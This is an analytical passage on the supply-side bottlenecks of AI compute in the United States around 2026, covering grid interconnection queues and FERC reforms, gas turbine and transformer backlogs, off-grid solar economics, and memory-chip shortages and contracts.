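The wait in Virginia is long because the existing lines are filling up and new sites increasingly need new ones. Virginia already has more data centres than any other region in the survey, and developers plan to add more than three times what it has now.

Atlanta takes twice as long as Dallas even though the two cities have the same operating and planned capacity in the survey, so demand alone can't explain the difference. Rules are a likelier reason. Texas lets a power plant connect without paying for upgrades to the wider network, then orders it to cut output when lines are full. Under this approach, which the industry calls "connect and manage", plants take about 23 months on average to go from request to agreement, compared with about 35 months for comparable plants elsewhere.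 Texas also gives priority to data centres that bring their own power, and lets customers connect on condition that they cut demand when the grid is short. PJM was still planning or discussing both measures when Song and colleagues made their comparison.

AI companies can choose where to build, so the longest waits limit them less. A company that can't wait seven years in Virginia can build in Dallas instead, especially if it plans to train models, because training doesn't have to happen near users. It can also buy a site whose owner applied for a grid connection years ago, or generate electricity on site. The head start of five or six years that the big cloud companies described to Wei would have been enough for Atlanta but not for Virginia. Waits in the faster regions could grow as more developers move there.

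### What FERC is doing about data centres

In October 2025, the US Secretary of Energy asked FERC to consider standard rules for connecting large electricity users. PJM (2025) responded a month later, warning that a uniform process would bring costs and complications that could undermine the goal of speed. On 18 June 2026, FERC ordered the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction to justify their existing rules or propose better ones within 60 days. In its order to PJM, FERC suggested defining a large user as a new site that connects to a high-voltage line and has a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts.

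The orders didn't change any rules by themselves (Foley & Lardner, *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*). They also fell short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). But FERC commissioner David LaCerte warned that the agency would impose its own solutions if the grid operators didn't act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*).

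On 16 November 2026, PJM proposed studying data centres and power plants together, in one year instead of two. Developers would get a quick first analysis and would then have to show earlier that their projects were ready (PJM Inside Lines, *PJM Plan Would Cut Interconnection Process Time in Half*, 2026). PJM has asked FERC to decide within 120 days, by mid-March 2027.

Saving a year would help, but a new site in Virginia would still take about six years. The saving may also be smaller. The Corporate Energy Buyers Association, which represents large customers, thinks the combined queue would slow down both data centres and power plants (Miller, 2026, *The Mid-Atlantic region needs energy solutions*). This is plausible partly because withdrawals already force engineers to repeat studies. If a one-gigawatt data centre dropped out of a combined group, the power plants in that group might need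 new studies too.

### Permits for transmission lines

Faster studies don't speed up permits for new lines, and FERC has little power over those permits. FERC can approve the route of an interstate gas pipeline, but states normally decide where electricity lines may run. A line that crosses three states may need approval from all three, even those where it serves no customers. FERC can step in only within corridors that the Department of Energy has designated, and generally only after a state has refused a line or failed to decide within a year.

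A transmission line across federal land also needs a review under the National Environmental Policy Act. Court cases and negotiations with landowners can add more time. Developers proposed SunZia, a line that carries wind power from New Mexico to Arizona, in 2006, but construction didn't begin until 2023.

Some data centres can be connected without a new transmission line. A grid owner can often replace the wires on existing towers with ones that carry more current, or add devices that steer power away from crowded lines. This usually requires far fewer permits because the route already exists. In its June orders, FERC asks grid operators to consider such technologies. They may save more time than a faster connection study if they make a new line unnecessary.

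### Cutting demand at peak hours

A data centre could also avoid waiting for upgrades by promising to use less electricity when the grid is busiest. Engineers normally assume that a new site will draw its full power at the yearly peak, so they can reject it even if the grid has spare capacity at almost every other hour. Song and colleagues cite an analysis finding that the US grid could take on 76 gigawatts of new demand, about 10% of its current peak, if the new users accepted cuts of 0.25%.

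Song and colleagues describe this as 0.25% of peak demand, but that can't be right. A tenth of the peak is 76 gigawatts, so the whole peak is about 760, and 0.25% of that is only 1.9 gigawatts. Such a small cut could hardly make room for 76. The figure makes sense if it means 0.25% of the electricity that the new users would otherwise consume in a year:

0.25% × 8,760 hours = about 22 hours a year at full power

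A data centre that switched off completely for 22 hours a year, or ran at half power for 44, would lose about six and a half days of computing over seven years. Connecting even one year sooner would gain it far more computing time than that, and batteries or backup generators could reduce the loss further.

The national total is too optimistic as a guide to any one region. Developers want to put 37.5 gigawatts, about half of the 76 gigawatts, in Virginia alone, where cuts of 22 hours a year might not be nearly enough. Peaks also tend to come during heatwaves and cold spells, when a site might have to cut its demand for several hours on several days in a row. A four-hour battery would cover only part of that and would have to recharge while the grid was still busy. According to Exelon's *Large Load Flexibility Problem Statement* (2026), engineers therefore have to simulate all 8,760 hours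 of the year for a site that relies on batteries, which makes the connection study harder.

SPP already offers a connection of this kind. Rules that FERC approved in June 2026 let a large customer use whatever capacity is available, for up to seven years, while it arranges a permanent supply and the grid's owner builds upgrades. SPP can interrupt the service when the grid is short of capacity. It also normally limits large customers to changing their demand by 20 megawatts a minute, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need 50 minutes to shut down or restart. SPP doesn't promise to limit interruptions to 22 hours a year, which could make lenders reluctant to finance a site that depends on the service.

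PJM has found it harder to get approval. In August 2026 it proposed a service under which it could cut off large customers that had not secured enough new generation. FERC rejected most of the plan on 9 October, finding that it intruded on the states' authority and might be discriminatory (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). These objections don't rule out every flexible connection, since FERC had approved SPP's service four months earlier. PJM's November plan includes an interim service for data centres waiting for upgrades, and other grid operators have proposed flexible options too (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*).

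Experience with power plants suggests that approval won't be enough. Since 2003, plants in most of the US have been able to choose a cheaper type of connection that doesn't guarantee they can deliver their power at busy times. Norris, Patino-Echeverri and colleagues, in *Is Energy-Only Interconnection Working?*, examined two decades of records and found that this type was neither cheaper nor faster than a full connection once a plant needed upgrades. The share of these plants that needed none fell from 80% to 10% as the grid filled up. The researchers blame engineering studies that still don't properly account for plant operators' willingness to cut output. Data centres could have the same problem if engineers keep assuming they will draw full power at the peak.

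## Turbines, transformers and on-site power

A data centre that generates its own electricity avoids the interconnection queue, but its owner must obtain generators. In most of the United States, large gas turbines are the cheapest way to run a big site around the clock without the grid. In 2026 their makers were signing contracts for delivery in the 2030s.

### Why large gas turbines are slow to obtain

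A gas turbine compresses air, burns gas in it and sends the hot exhaust through rows of blades, which turn a generator. A simple-cycle plant lets the exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses it to boil water for a steam turbine, which increases the plant's electricity output by roughly half without burning more gas.

GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power in Japan make most of the large turbines. Mark Nelson, who runs the consultancy Radiant Energy Group, told Fortune that only a few companies can make the most efficient models.

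The blades are among the hardest parts of a gas turbine to make. Those nearest the flame spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their metal. Foundries cast them from nickel alloys, often as a single crystal, because hot metal under load tends to fail where crystals meet. The foundry forms narrow channels for cooling air inside each blade by pouring the metal around a ceramic core, which it later dissolves. The blade then gets a heat-resistant coating. A small flaw can ruin a blade, and new workers need years to become good at the job. The same few foundries also supply jet engine makers.

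In S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026), Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power says the constraint is the capacity of the whole supply chain, not demand or capital. He is probably right that customers have enough capital, but that doesn't show that turbine makers and foundries are investing as much as they could. After years of overcapacity, they have reasons to be careful.

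GE Vernova has expanded mostly inside its existing factories. In *GE Vernova Inc ($GEV) Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), chief executive Scott Strazik said the company had installed almost 200 new machines that year and hired about 800 production workers. By mid-2026 it had installed about 325 machines, according to Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026). The company planned to reach yearly output of 20 gigawatts in the third quarter of 2026, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030, so it needs about four years to raise output by half even without putting up many new buildings.

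### Order books and delivery dates

Turbine makers count two kinds of customer commitment. A firm order is a contract to buy a turbine. In a slot reservation, the customer makes a down payment to hold a place in the production schedule before settling the final contract.

| Maker | Date | Firm orders | Reserved slots | Deliveries on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | end of June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 2031 |
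| Siemens Energy | end of March 2026 | about 60 GW | not given | 2029 and 2030, filling quickly |
| Mitsubishi Power | June 2026 | not given | not given | 2031–2034 |

At 20 gigawatts a year, GE Vernova would need 5.8 years, until the spring of 2032, to deliver all 116 gigawatts. Its planned expansion brings that date forward. If it builds 10 gigawatts in the second half of 2026, 20 in 2027, 24 in 2028, 27 in 2029 and 30 in 2030, it will have delivered 111 gigawatts by the end of 2030 and will finish the rest about two months later.

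This closely matches the dates customers heard. In July 2026 GE Vernova was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). The formula gives that date only if reserved slots count in full. On firm orders alone, the factories would be free by the end of 2028. GE Vernova therefore seems to treat reserved slots as taken, so a new buyer has to wait behind customers who could still back out.

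If half the reservations fell through, the next free slot would move up to early 2030. There is little sign of that so far. Customers turned 10 gigawatts of reservations into firm orders in the second quarter of 2026, and Siemens Energy expects its own customers to take 6–12 months on average to do the same.

Slow production is a bigger risk to the 2031 date. GE Vernova shipped only 3 gigawatts in that quarter, a pace of 12 a year. Shipments vary a lot from quarter to quarter, but at that pace the order book would last almost ten years.

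The queue has kept growing. GE Vernova had 62 gigawatts under contract in September 2025 and reported 83 at the end of that year. It signed another 52 in the first nine months of 2026 and expected to have at least 130 under contract by year-end, according to ServerNews' *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд* (2026). On the same production plan, 130 gigawatts would keep the factories busy until almost the end of 2031. A customer who joins the queue at the end of 2026 would wait about five years, slightly longer than one who joined in July, even though output is rising.

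The other two makers have similar queues. Siemens Energy expected orders and reservations to total 90–100 gigawatts by the end of September 2026, according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026). Cavada says the wait for a new Mitsubishi installation has grown from two years just after the pandemic to five or more.

Siemens Energy expects the world to add 110–120 gigawatts of gas turbines a year, of which 70–80 are unrelated to data centres. That leaves 30–50 gigawatts a year for data centres, compared with the 20–30 gigawatts of AI chips that Patel expects chipmakers to produce in 2026. AI companies could get more turbines by outbidding utilities, much as chip designers outbid phone makers. Siemens Energy says customers already pay extra for fast delivery, and *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) describes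 buyers reserving factory slots years ahead.

High prices also attract competitors. ServerNews reports that South Korea's Doosan Enerbility has overtaken Siemens Energy in the number of gas turbine orders from the United States. That gives American buyers another supplier, although a new maker still needs cast blades.

### Transformers

Transformers change the voltage of electricity. Power plants use large ones to raise it for high-voltage lines, and data centres use them to lower it again. Each has copper wound around a core of grain-oriented steel, which carries magnetic fields with little loss. Manufacturers build the largest transformers to order. Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues (2026) note in *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* that suppliers of this steel, grid transformers and high-voltage circuit breakers often have backlogs of several years.

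Prolec GE, which sells transformers mainly to American customers, had about $4 billion of unfilled orders in mid-2025 and expected $3 billion of revenue that year. Dividing the backlog by annual revenue gives a wait of 16 months. This is an average across all its products, from small units for local networks to the large ones that connect power plants, so the wait for large ones is probably longer. The backlog also leaves out framework agreements with regular customers, who may reserve future capacity before they place orders.

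Prolec has expanded factories in Louisiana and Mexico and is enlarging one in North Carolina. GE Vernova agreed in October 2025 to buy the half of Prolec it didn't own, and expected Prolec's revenue to grow about 10% a year and pass $4 billion in 2028. Some of that growth would come from higher prices, and GE Vernova expects the North American market to grow at about the same rate, so the wait for transformers may not get much shorter.

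Leaving the grid avoids only some of these transformers. A gas plant at a data centre still needs them to raise the generators' voltage for distribution around the site and to lower it at each hall. Solid-state transformers, which replace much of the steel and copper with power electronics, may eventually help. GE Vernova was still developing prototypes in July 2026 and has since received an order for a 6-megawatt unit from a large cloud company.

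### How long power plants take to build

| Plant | Time to build | What else can delay it |
|---|---|---|
| Solar with batteries, off the grid | 24 months, including permits | Land, imported panels and batteries |
| Simple-cycle gas | 40 months | Turbine queue, gas supply, air permit |
| Combined-cycle gas | 42 months | The same |
| Nuclear, United States | a little over 10 years | Licensing before construction |
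| Nuclear, China | typically 5–7 years | Licensing before construction |

The solar and gas figures come from Newkirk and colleagues, who took the gas figures from the US Energy Information Administration. Builders can do most of the work on a gas plant while they wait for the turbine. Newkirk and colleagues assume that 30% has to follow its arrival:

time to power = turbine delivery + 30% × construction time

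If the turbine arrives after 36 months and the remaining work takes another 12, a simple-cycle plant takes 48 months. With a five-year wait for the turbine, it takes six years. Most of the construction can be done during the wait, so faster building crews could save a year at most.

The American nuclear figure is for the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which began operating in 2023 and 2024. Their owners had applied for a licence in 2008. China built the same type of reactor at Sanmen, where the first one took about nine years. China usually builds reactors much faster, so the unfamiliar design probably caused much of the delay at Vogtle, and American law probably caused less of it than one might infer from the ten-year total. A reactor ordered in 2026 is very unlikely to power AI chips before the 2030s.

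### Power without a large turbine

Patel argues that power will not stop AI from scaling in the United States. One reason to agree is that a data centre can use many kinds of generator. Utilities prefer large turbines because these burn less fuel per unit of electricity, but an AI company in a hurry can accept less efficient generators.

Aeroderivative turbines are jet engines adapted to drive a generator. Most produce a few tens of megawatts and arrive largely assembled. GE Vernova took orders for 61 aeroderivatives and 52 large turbines in the second quarter of 2026. At 30–50 megawatts each, the aeroderivatives would total about 2–3 gigawatts.

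Piston engines like those in ships produce up to about 20 megawatts each, so a gigawatt takes more than fifty. But they come from different factories than turbines and contain no turbine blades. Fuel cells produce electricity from gas by a chemical reaction instead of burning it. They are expensive but cause little local air pollution, and a site can add them in small blocks.

Small generators also need less backup. Suppose a site needs a gigawatt and has to keep running when any one unit fails. With 500-megawatt turbines it needs three, or 50% more capacity than it uses. With 40-megawatt turbines it needs 26, or 4% more. In practice the site would need several spares, because more than one unit can be out of service at a time, but smaller turbines would still require less backup capacity.

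A site powered by solar panels and batteries does not depend on turbine makers or the gas network. The owner has to buy enough panels to run the site while charging the batteries, and enough batteries to last through the night and cloudy weather.

### What expensive power adds to the cost of a chip

Newkirk and colleagues plan 131 megawatts of supply for 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 1.31 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the cooling. If a gas plant costs $2,500 per kilowatt, that capacity costs about $3,300 per chip. An owner who pays it off over 15 years at 10% interest would pay about $430 per chip a year, or 5 cents an hour.

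Doubling the price of the whole plant therefore adds 5 cents to an hourly cost that Patel puts at $1.40. If the owner expects a grid connection after five years and wants the plant paid off by then, doubling its price adds 10 cents.

Less efficient generators also burn more fuel per kilowatt-hour. An H100 uses about one kilowatt on average, including cooling, so each extra cent per kilowatt-hour adds roughly a cent to its hourly cost. Newkirk and colleagues find that aeroderivative plants of 10–20 megawatts in eastern Colorado produce electricity for 25–30 cents per kilowatt-hour, about 15 cents more than the largest gas plants in their comparison. Using such a plant would raise the chip's hourly cost by around 11%.

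Delay costs far more than this. An H100 rented out at $2.40 an hour brings in about $21,000 a year, so an owner with idle chips could pay twice the normal price for a power plant and still make more money if it arrived two months sooner.

This explains why AI companies will accept almost any price for power, but not how much they can get. A high bid moves one buyer ahead of others in the queue, but total supply grows only when manufacturers build more generators.

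### The speed-to-power study

In a November 2026 study, Newkirk and colleagues compared four ways to power a data centre at 4,317 locations across the continental United States. The options were a grid connection, off-grid gas turbines with diesel backup, and two versions of off-grid solar with batteries.

The solar versions differ in their wiring. Panels, batteries and chips all use direct current (DC), while the grid and most data centres distribute alternating current (AC). An all-DC site avoids converting the power to AC and back.

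For each location, the researchers simulated a site full of H100s hour by hour, using local weather to calculate the cooling load and solar output. They then looked for the cheapest design of each off-grid type that could run the whole site for at least 99% of the hours in a year. The options for gas included 16 turbine models. The costs cover 27 years and include replacing the batteries in year 13.

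Counting only the cost of electricity, the grid was usually cheaper. The all-DC solar system cost 18% less than the AC version on average, a saving of 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. In West Texas, the DC system cost 27 cents per kilowatt-hour and the AC system 33 cents. The price of solar power depended much more on the five cloudiest days than on yearly sunshine. A dry site in Colorado and a foggy one in northern California get about the same amount of sun in a year, but electricity costs 21 cents at the Colorado site and 61 cents at the California site.

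The researchers then added the value of the computing that a company loses while it waits:

lost value = number of idle chips × hours of waiting × rent per chip-hour

The analysis assumed a rent of $2.40 per chip per hour and waits of two years for solar, four for gas and two and a half to five for the grid. A site with 100,000 chips might have a choice between solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour after two years and grid power at 5.5 cents after five. Waiting three more years for the grid would lose $6.3 billion in rent. Solar power would cost about $190 million a year more, so the rent earned by starting early would cover the extra cost for more than 30 years.

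| Cheapest option once waiting has a price | Gas takes 4 years | Gas takes 3 years |
|---|---|---|
| All-DC solar with batteries | 85% of locations | 56% |
| Grid connection | 15% | 9% |
| Gas turbines | almost none | 35% |

A company that orders a large turbine now cannot meet the three-year case. The four-year case assumes delivery in 36 months, which is also faster than the main makers can deliver with their current orders, though it may still apply to a company that has already reserved a turbine. Newkirk and colleagues did not include piston engines, wind power or sites that combine several sources in the comparison, so gas could do better than these results suggest.

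The loss from waiting is less certain. The formula counts the full rent, as if the company had already bought the chips and they were sitting idle. A company that hasn't bought them yet loses only its profit, which is about $1.00 per chip-hour on Patel's figures. Newkirk and colleagues calculate that in the median location, solar is a better choice than the grid only if a chip-hour is worth more than $1.61. At $1.00, the grid would be the better choice in most of the country.

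The right value for lost computing time depends on whether power or chips are the bottleneck. When power is scarce and chips are sitting in warehouses, the loss is close to the full rent. When chips are scarce, as TSMC's customers say they are in 2026, a company can send them to a site that already has power and loses much less. For a leading AI developer, though, an hour of computing may be worth far more than the rent of an H100. The study makes a strong case for on-site solar in the sunniest regions and for companies that are short of power. Its 85% figure is too high as a general forecast, because it is a share of places on a map, and developers aren't considering most of them for data centres.

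The study also assumes that a developer can get land without delay and that large DC systems work as planned. Some of the safety equipment isn't on the market yet, and most electricians know only AC. A developer could use AC instead, which by the study's estimate would take just as long to build and add roughly 9 cents to a chip's hourly cost.

Land is harder to replace. Newkirk and colleagues allow 4.17 acres per megawatt of panels. Even in a sunny place, panels produce about a quarter of their rated output on average, so a one-gigawatt site would need around 20 square miles, plus extra to allow for bad weather. Two years may be realistic for the 131-megawatt site in the study, but to finish a gigawatt site as quickly, a developer would have to work on many parts of it at once.

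### Permits, pipelines and new queues

Turbines and piston engines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog. A data centre that runs dozens of them can count as a large source of pollution and then needs a Clean Air Act permit before construction, as a fab does. According to ServerNews, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI faces a possible $6.1 million fine over the construction of a data centre in Mississippi and a new lawsuit over its gas turbines. A court order to switch the turbines off would do far more damage than the fine, which would hardly deter anyone because 100,000 H100s generate about that much revenue in a day.

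Gas also has to reach the site. A gigawatt of power from simple-cycle plants takes about 270 million cubic feet of gas a day, based on the fuel use that Newkirk and colleagues calculate. That is more than a million American homes use. Few places can draw that much from an existing pipeline without new pipes or compressors. Developers can build beside a major pipeline, as some do in Texas, but this limits their choice of sites and may leave them far from the fibre-optic cables and workers they need.

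Makers of small generators can also build up long backlogs. Aeroderivative turbines already share GE Vernova's order book with its large turbines, and both need similar blades. Newkirk and colleagues expect developers to eventually use up the rental turbines and spare grid capacity that many now rely on. Small generators therefore help most over the next few years. After that, much will depend on how fast their makers expand, and on solar panels and batteries, whose makers already produce in far larger volumes.

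### The comparison with China

China adds power plants much faster than the United States. Judging by figures from its National Energy Administration, it added about 540 gigawatts in 2025, including roughly 315 of solar and 120 of wind. The US Energy Information Administration counted about 53 gigawatts of new capacity that year. China uses about two and a half times as much electricity, so relative to electricity use it added about four times as much capacity. The real gap is a little smaller, because the American figure leaves out rooftop solar.

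Chinese solar panels produce about a seventh of their rated output on average, and wind turbines about a quarter, so the new ones will supply an average of around 75 gigawatts over the year. That is still about three times the power needed to run a year's production of AI chips at the 2026 rate.

The comparison provides little information about gas turbines. China buys them too, and Cavada names it as the third large source of demand, after the United States and the Middle East. China's power capacity grows faster mainly because the country builds so many plants that don't need gas turbines.

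Most of the delay for American solar power isn't physical. An off-grid solar plant with batteries takes about two years to permit and build, while the typical American power plant that opened in 2025 had waited five years or more since its connection request. Roughly three of those years went on studies, grid upgrades, contracts and finance. Some of the grid work is physical, but China's pace suggests that a country that is always building power lines can do this work much faster.

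A gas plant ordered in late 2026 will take about six years to complete. Construction takes only three and a half of those years, and the other two and a half are spent waiting in the queue for turbines. Turbine makers and their foundries could shorten that wait by expanding.

Changing permitting rules alone would not let the United States match China's pace. China makes most of the world's solar panels and batteries and has crews that install them every day. American developers can import the equipment, but Newkirk and colleagues warn that a trade dispute could interrupt the supply. Building panel and battery factories at home would add another lead time.

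## Why manufacturers expand more slowly than buyers want

Memory makers could have avoided the 2026 shortage by starting new fabs in 2022 or 2023, and turbine makers could have shorter queues if they had expanded then. But a factory costs money for years before it earns any, and it keeps losing money if demand has fallen by the time it opens. Unless a contract provides otherwise, the supplier bears that loss, while the customer who wanted the extra capacity buys less.

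### The cost of building too much

Suppose a chipmaker is considering a $30 billion memory fab. By Exyte's split, about $6 billion goes on the building and $24 billion on tools. If the company writes off the building over 30 years and the tools over six, depreciation is $4.2 billion a year. A 10% return for investors adds another $3 billion, and staff, power and maintenance that the company can't cut in a slump add perhaps $1.8 billion. The fab then costs $9 billion a year, however few chips it makes.

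Assume that a full fab at ordinary prices earns exactly $9 billion after paying for materials, so investors get their 10% and nothing more. If demand is weak and the fab stands half idle, the company loses $4.5 billion a year. If demand stays strong and the margin on each chip doubles, a full fab earns $18 billion, and a company that didn't build one misses out on $9 billion a year. Building pays if the probability of strong demand is higher than

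loss in a glut ÷ (loss in a glut + extra profit in a boom)

With these numbers that is 4.5 ÷ 13.5, or one in three. The answer changes a lot if the boom is weaker or the glut also drives down prices:

| | Boom adds $9 billion a year | Boom adds $3 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Glut leaves the fab half idle (loss of $4.5 billion) | 33% | 60% |
| Glut also halves the margin per chip (loss of $6.75 billion) | 43% | 69% |

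The example leaves out the construction years, when the company pays for a fab that earns nothing, so the real thresholds are higher.

It also leaves out the company's other fabs. Micron's sales in the quarter to May 2026 were about $166 billion at a yearly rate. If the output of one more fab lowered memory prices by 5%, Micron would lose about $8.3 billion a year on what it already sells, nearly all of the $9 billion that the new fab could add. A company with a large share of the market therefore profits from a shortage and has less reason to end it. But it can't hold back for long, because if its rivals build, prices fall anyway and it also loses customers. For this reason, memory makers have often expanded at the same time.

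### How memory went from glut to shortage

*How one chip stock reversed the global tech selloff* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes memory as historically the most cyclical part of the chip industry: prices spike, companies overinvest, the new supply floods the market, and they cut back until the next shortage. In the last slump, sales of PCs and phones fell after the pandemic. Samsung's chip division reported an operating loss of about 15 trillion won ($11 billion) for 2023, SK Hynix lost 7.7 trillion won, and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its financial year. SK Hynix cut its investment by more than half. The memory makers then went several years without building new fabs, just as AI companies began to buy far more HBM.

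In the quarter to May 2026, Micron (2026) reported revenue four and a half times that of a year earlier. Its cost of goods sold rose only 10%, so most of the extra revenue must have come from higher prices. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026, a rate that would recover its entire 2023 loss in less than nine days.

Epoch AI estimates that memory rose from 52% of spending on AI chip components in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025. Prices are still climbing, but more slowly. Micron's prices for DRAM, the memory stacked to make HBM, rose about 60% in the quarter to May and by a high-teens percentage in the next. The research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for conventional DRAM would rise 10–15% in the last quarter of the year, according to *Memory squeeze set to tighten through 2028, Micron says* (Swain, 2026).

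SK Hynix says its HBM customers are asking for more than twice what it can supply. Some plan to use stacks of eight memory chips instead of 12 so they can equip more processors with the memory they get (董, 2026, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*).

New fabs will add little to the memory supply before 2028. Micron expects the first wafers from its new fab in Idaho in mid-2027 and plans to open a second one there in late 2028. Its chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, says a new fab's output becomes meaningful only a few quarters after it starts. Samsung says it takes more than three years to go from building a fab to production, according to 董 in *三星电话会：存储供不应求“明年比今年更紧张”*. The next generations of HBM also need larger chips with more layers of wiring, so each wafer will yield less memory, and total output will grow less than the number of new fabs suggests.

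The latest forecasts come from the three companies' autumn earnings calls. *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) covers SK Hynix, and *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상* (권, 2026) covers Samsung.

| Company | Reported | Outlook for the shortage | Output already promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| SK Hynix | 28 October 2026 | could last through 2030 | over 50% of 2027 and 2028 capacity |
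| Samsung | 29 October 2026 | continues in 2028 | all HBM for 2027; aims for 60–70% of capacity in 2030 |
| Micron | 1 October 2026 | much tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026; no end in sight | over 75% of 2027 output |

Sellers benefit when customers expect a long shortage, because that expectation supports prices and encourages customers to sign contracts. Investors are less convinced that the shortage will last. SK Hynix's share price jumped 10.9% on the day of its results but was still about half its mid-year peak, which Ganglani attributes to fears of a slowdown in AI spending. Samsung's shares fell after it reported record profits, according to The Irish Times' *Samsung sees AI chip shortage worsening* (2026). The signed contracts are better evidence than the forecasts, but they show what customers expect to need, not what AI will earn.

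### How growth plans shrink along the supply chain

SK Hynix's finance chief expects the big cloud companies to raise their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, but he expects the amount of DRAM sold to grow by only about 25%. ASML plans to build 30% more EUV machines that year, and GE Vernova plans to raise its turbine output by about 10% a year until 2028.

Some of this difference arises because AI companies are only some of a supplier's customers. If they buy a third of its output and double their orders while everyone else's stay flat, the supplier needs to grow by only a third. Price increases also raise spending without raising the number of memory chips.

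The rest comes from caution, which compounds because each supplier discounts its customer's forecast. Suppose an AI developer plans to triple its compute, which is growth of 200%. If the cloud company, the chip designer, the chipmaker and the toolmaker each plan for four-fifths of the growth their customer expects, the toolmaker plans for growth of only 82%, which is less than a doubling of its output.

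Suppliers have good reason to discount customers' forecasts, since buyers in a shortage tend to ask for more than they need and cut their orders when it ends. Turbine makers have already suffered heavy losses from excess capacity. In 2017 Siemens estimated that the world's factories could build about 400 large gas turbines a year, while demand was heading for about 110. Siemens and General Electric cut thousands of jobs, and General Electric wrote down the value of its power business by about $22 billion in 2018.

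Elon Musk, whose companies buy chips for cars, robots and data centres, considers suppliers too cautious about expanding. He said that Samsung, TSMC, Micron and others have a maximum rate at which they are comfortable expanding, and that it is "much less than we would like" (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*).

### Contracts that pass the risk to buyers

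A buyer can persuade a cautious supplier to expand by taking on some of the risk. Turbine customers do this by paying to reserve a production slot, and memory makers now ask their customers to take on much more. By June 2026 Micron had signed 16 five-year "take-or-pay" contracts, under which customers pay for an agreed volume of memory whether or not they take it.

The contracts set a maximum price, which is about the market price of spring 2026, and a minimum price. The minimum would give Micron a gross margin of just over 60%, better than its best quarter in any earlier boom. At Micron's 85% margin, a chip that sold for $100 in the spring cost about $15 to make. At a margin of just over 60%, it would sell for about $40, so prices could fall by about 60% before the minimum price took effect.

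These contracts guarantee Micron at least $100 billion of revenue, or $20 billion a year, according to S&P Global (2026). If the $20 billion assumes the lowest price, it covers chips that would sell for about $50 billion at mid-2026 prices, or roughly 30% of Micron's sales. Customers have backed the guarantee with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay. If every customer broke its contract, Micron would have $22 billion of the $100 billion secured and would have to pursue the customers for the rest.

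SK Hynix has similar agreements with 14 customers, usually for five years, with deposits and an agreed price range. Samsung has signed ten large customers and is negotiating with another ten.

Five-year contracts are short compared with the life of a fab. Micron's run from 2026 to 2030, so they cover only about two years of output from the Idaho fab that opens in late 2028. After that, Micron will still have several years of tool costs to recover without those contracts. 권 and 박 (2026) report in *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청* that some of SK Hynix's customers have asked for contracts longer than five years. Longer contracts would do more to justify new fabs than larger deposits on contracts of the same length.

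AI developers have taken on even larger obligations. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, in a securities filing for its planned stock-market listing. Its third-quarter revenue was $17 billion, so the commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that rate. Anthropic can afford them only if it keeps growing quickly.

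The risk has therefore moved from chipmakers to their customers and partly on to AI developers, and a slump in AI would test all these guarantees at the same time. Google or Microsoft could pay for unwanted memory with income from their other businesses, but an AI developer whose revenue stalled might not be able to pay for its computing capacity. The cloud companies that built that capacity would then have less money for chips. Patel says the share prices of Oracle and CoreWeave, which rent computing capacity to OpenAI, fell sharply in late 2025 because investors doubted that OpenAI could pay.

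### Terafab

Musk has responded to cautious suppliers by planning his own fab. SpaceX and Tesla will initially invest $16.8 billion in Terafab, their joint venture in Grimes County, Texas, according to Evertiq's *SpaceX, Tesla to initially spend $16.8 billion on Texas chip plant* (2026). Intel joined in April 2026, and Musk plans to use its 14A manufacturing process, which he said that month was "not yet totally complete". Tesla is also building a $3 billion research fab in Austin that will make a few thousand wafers a month, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla to Spend $3 Billion on Chip Fab, Taps Intel for Support* (2026).

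*Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab* (Jin, 2026) reports that by late September 2026 builders had poured concrete foundations at the Grimes County site and were still clearing land. In October, Musk gave the third quarter of 2028 as the target for volume production, with "big error bars" (Reuters, *SpaceX and Tesla's Terafab Targets 2028 For Volume Chip Production, Says Musk*, 2026). SemiWiki reports that SpaceX has warned investors it may miss its Terafab goals or never reach them.

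The target looks very optimistic. American fabs of the 2010s took 918 days on average from the start of construction to first production. At that pace, if work began in mid-2026, Terafab would begin production around the start of 2029 and would then have to raise its yield. Samsung needed about five years at Taylor, even though it had long experience of making chips and an existing process. Musk's xAI built a data centre far faster than the industry thought possible, but a fab also has to produce working chips.

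Terafab's long-term goal is a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing power a year. At Patel's figure of 3.5 EUV machines per gigawatt, that would take 3,500 machines. ASML's plans imply that about 645 will be installed worldwide by 2030, so even a tenth of the goal would take more than half of them.

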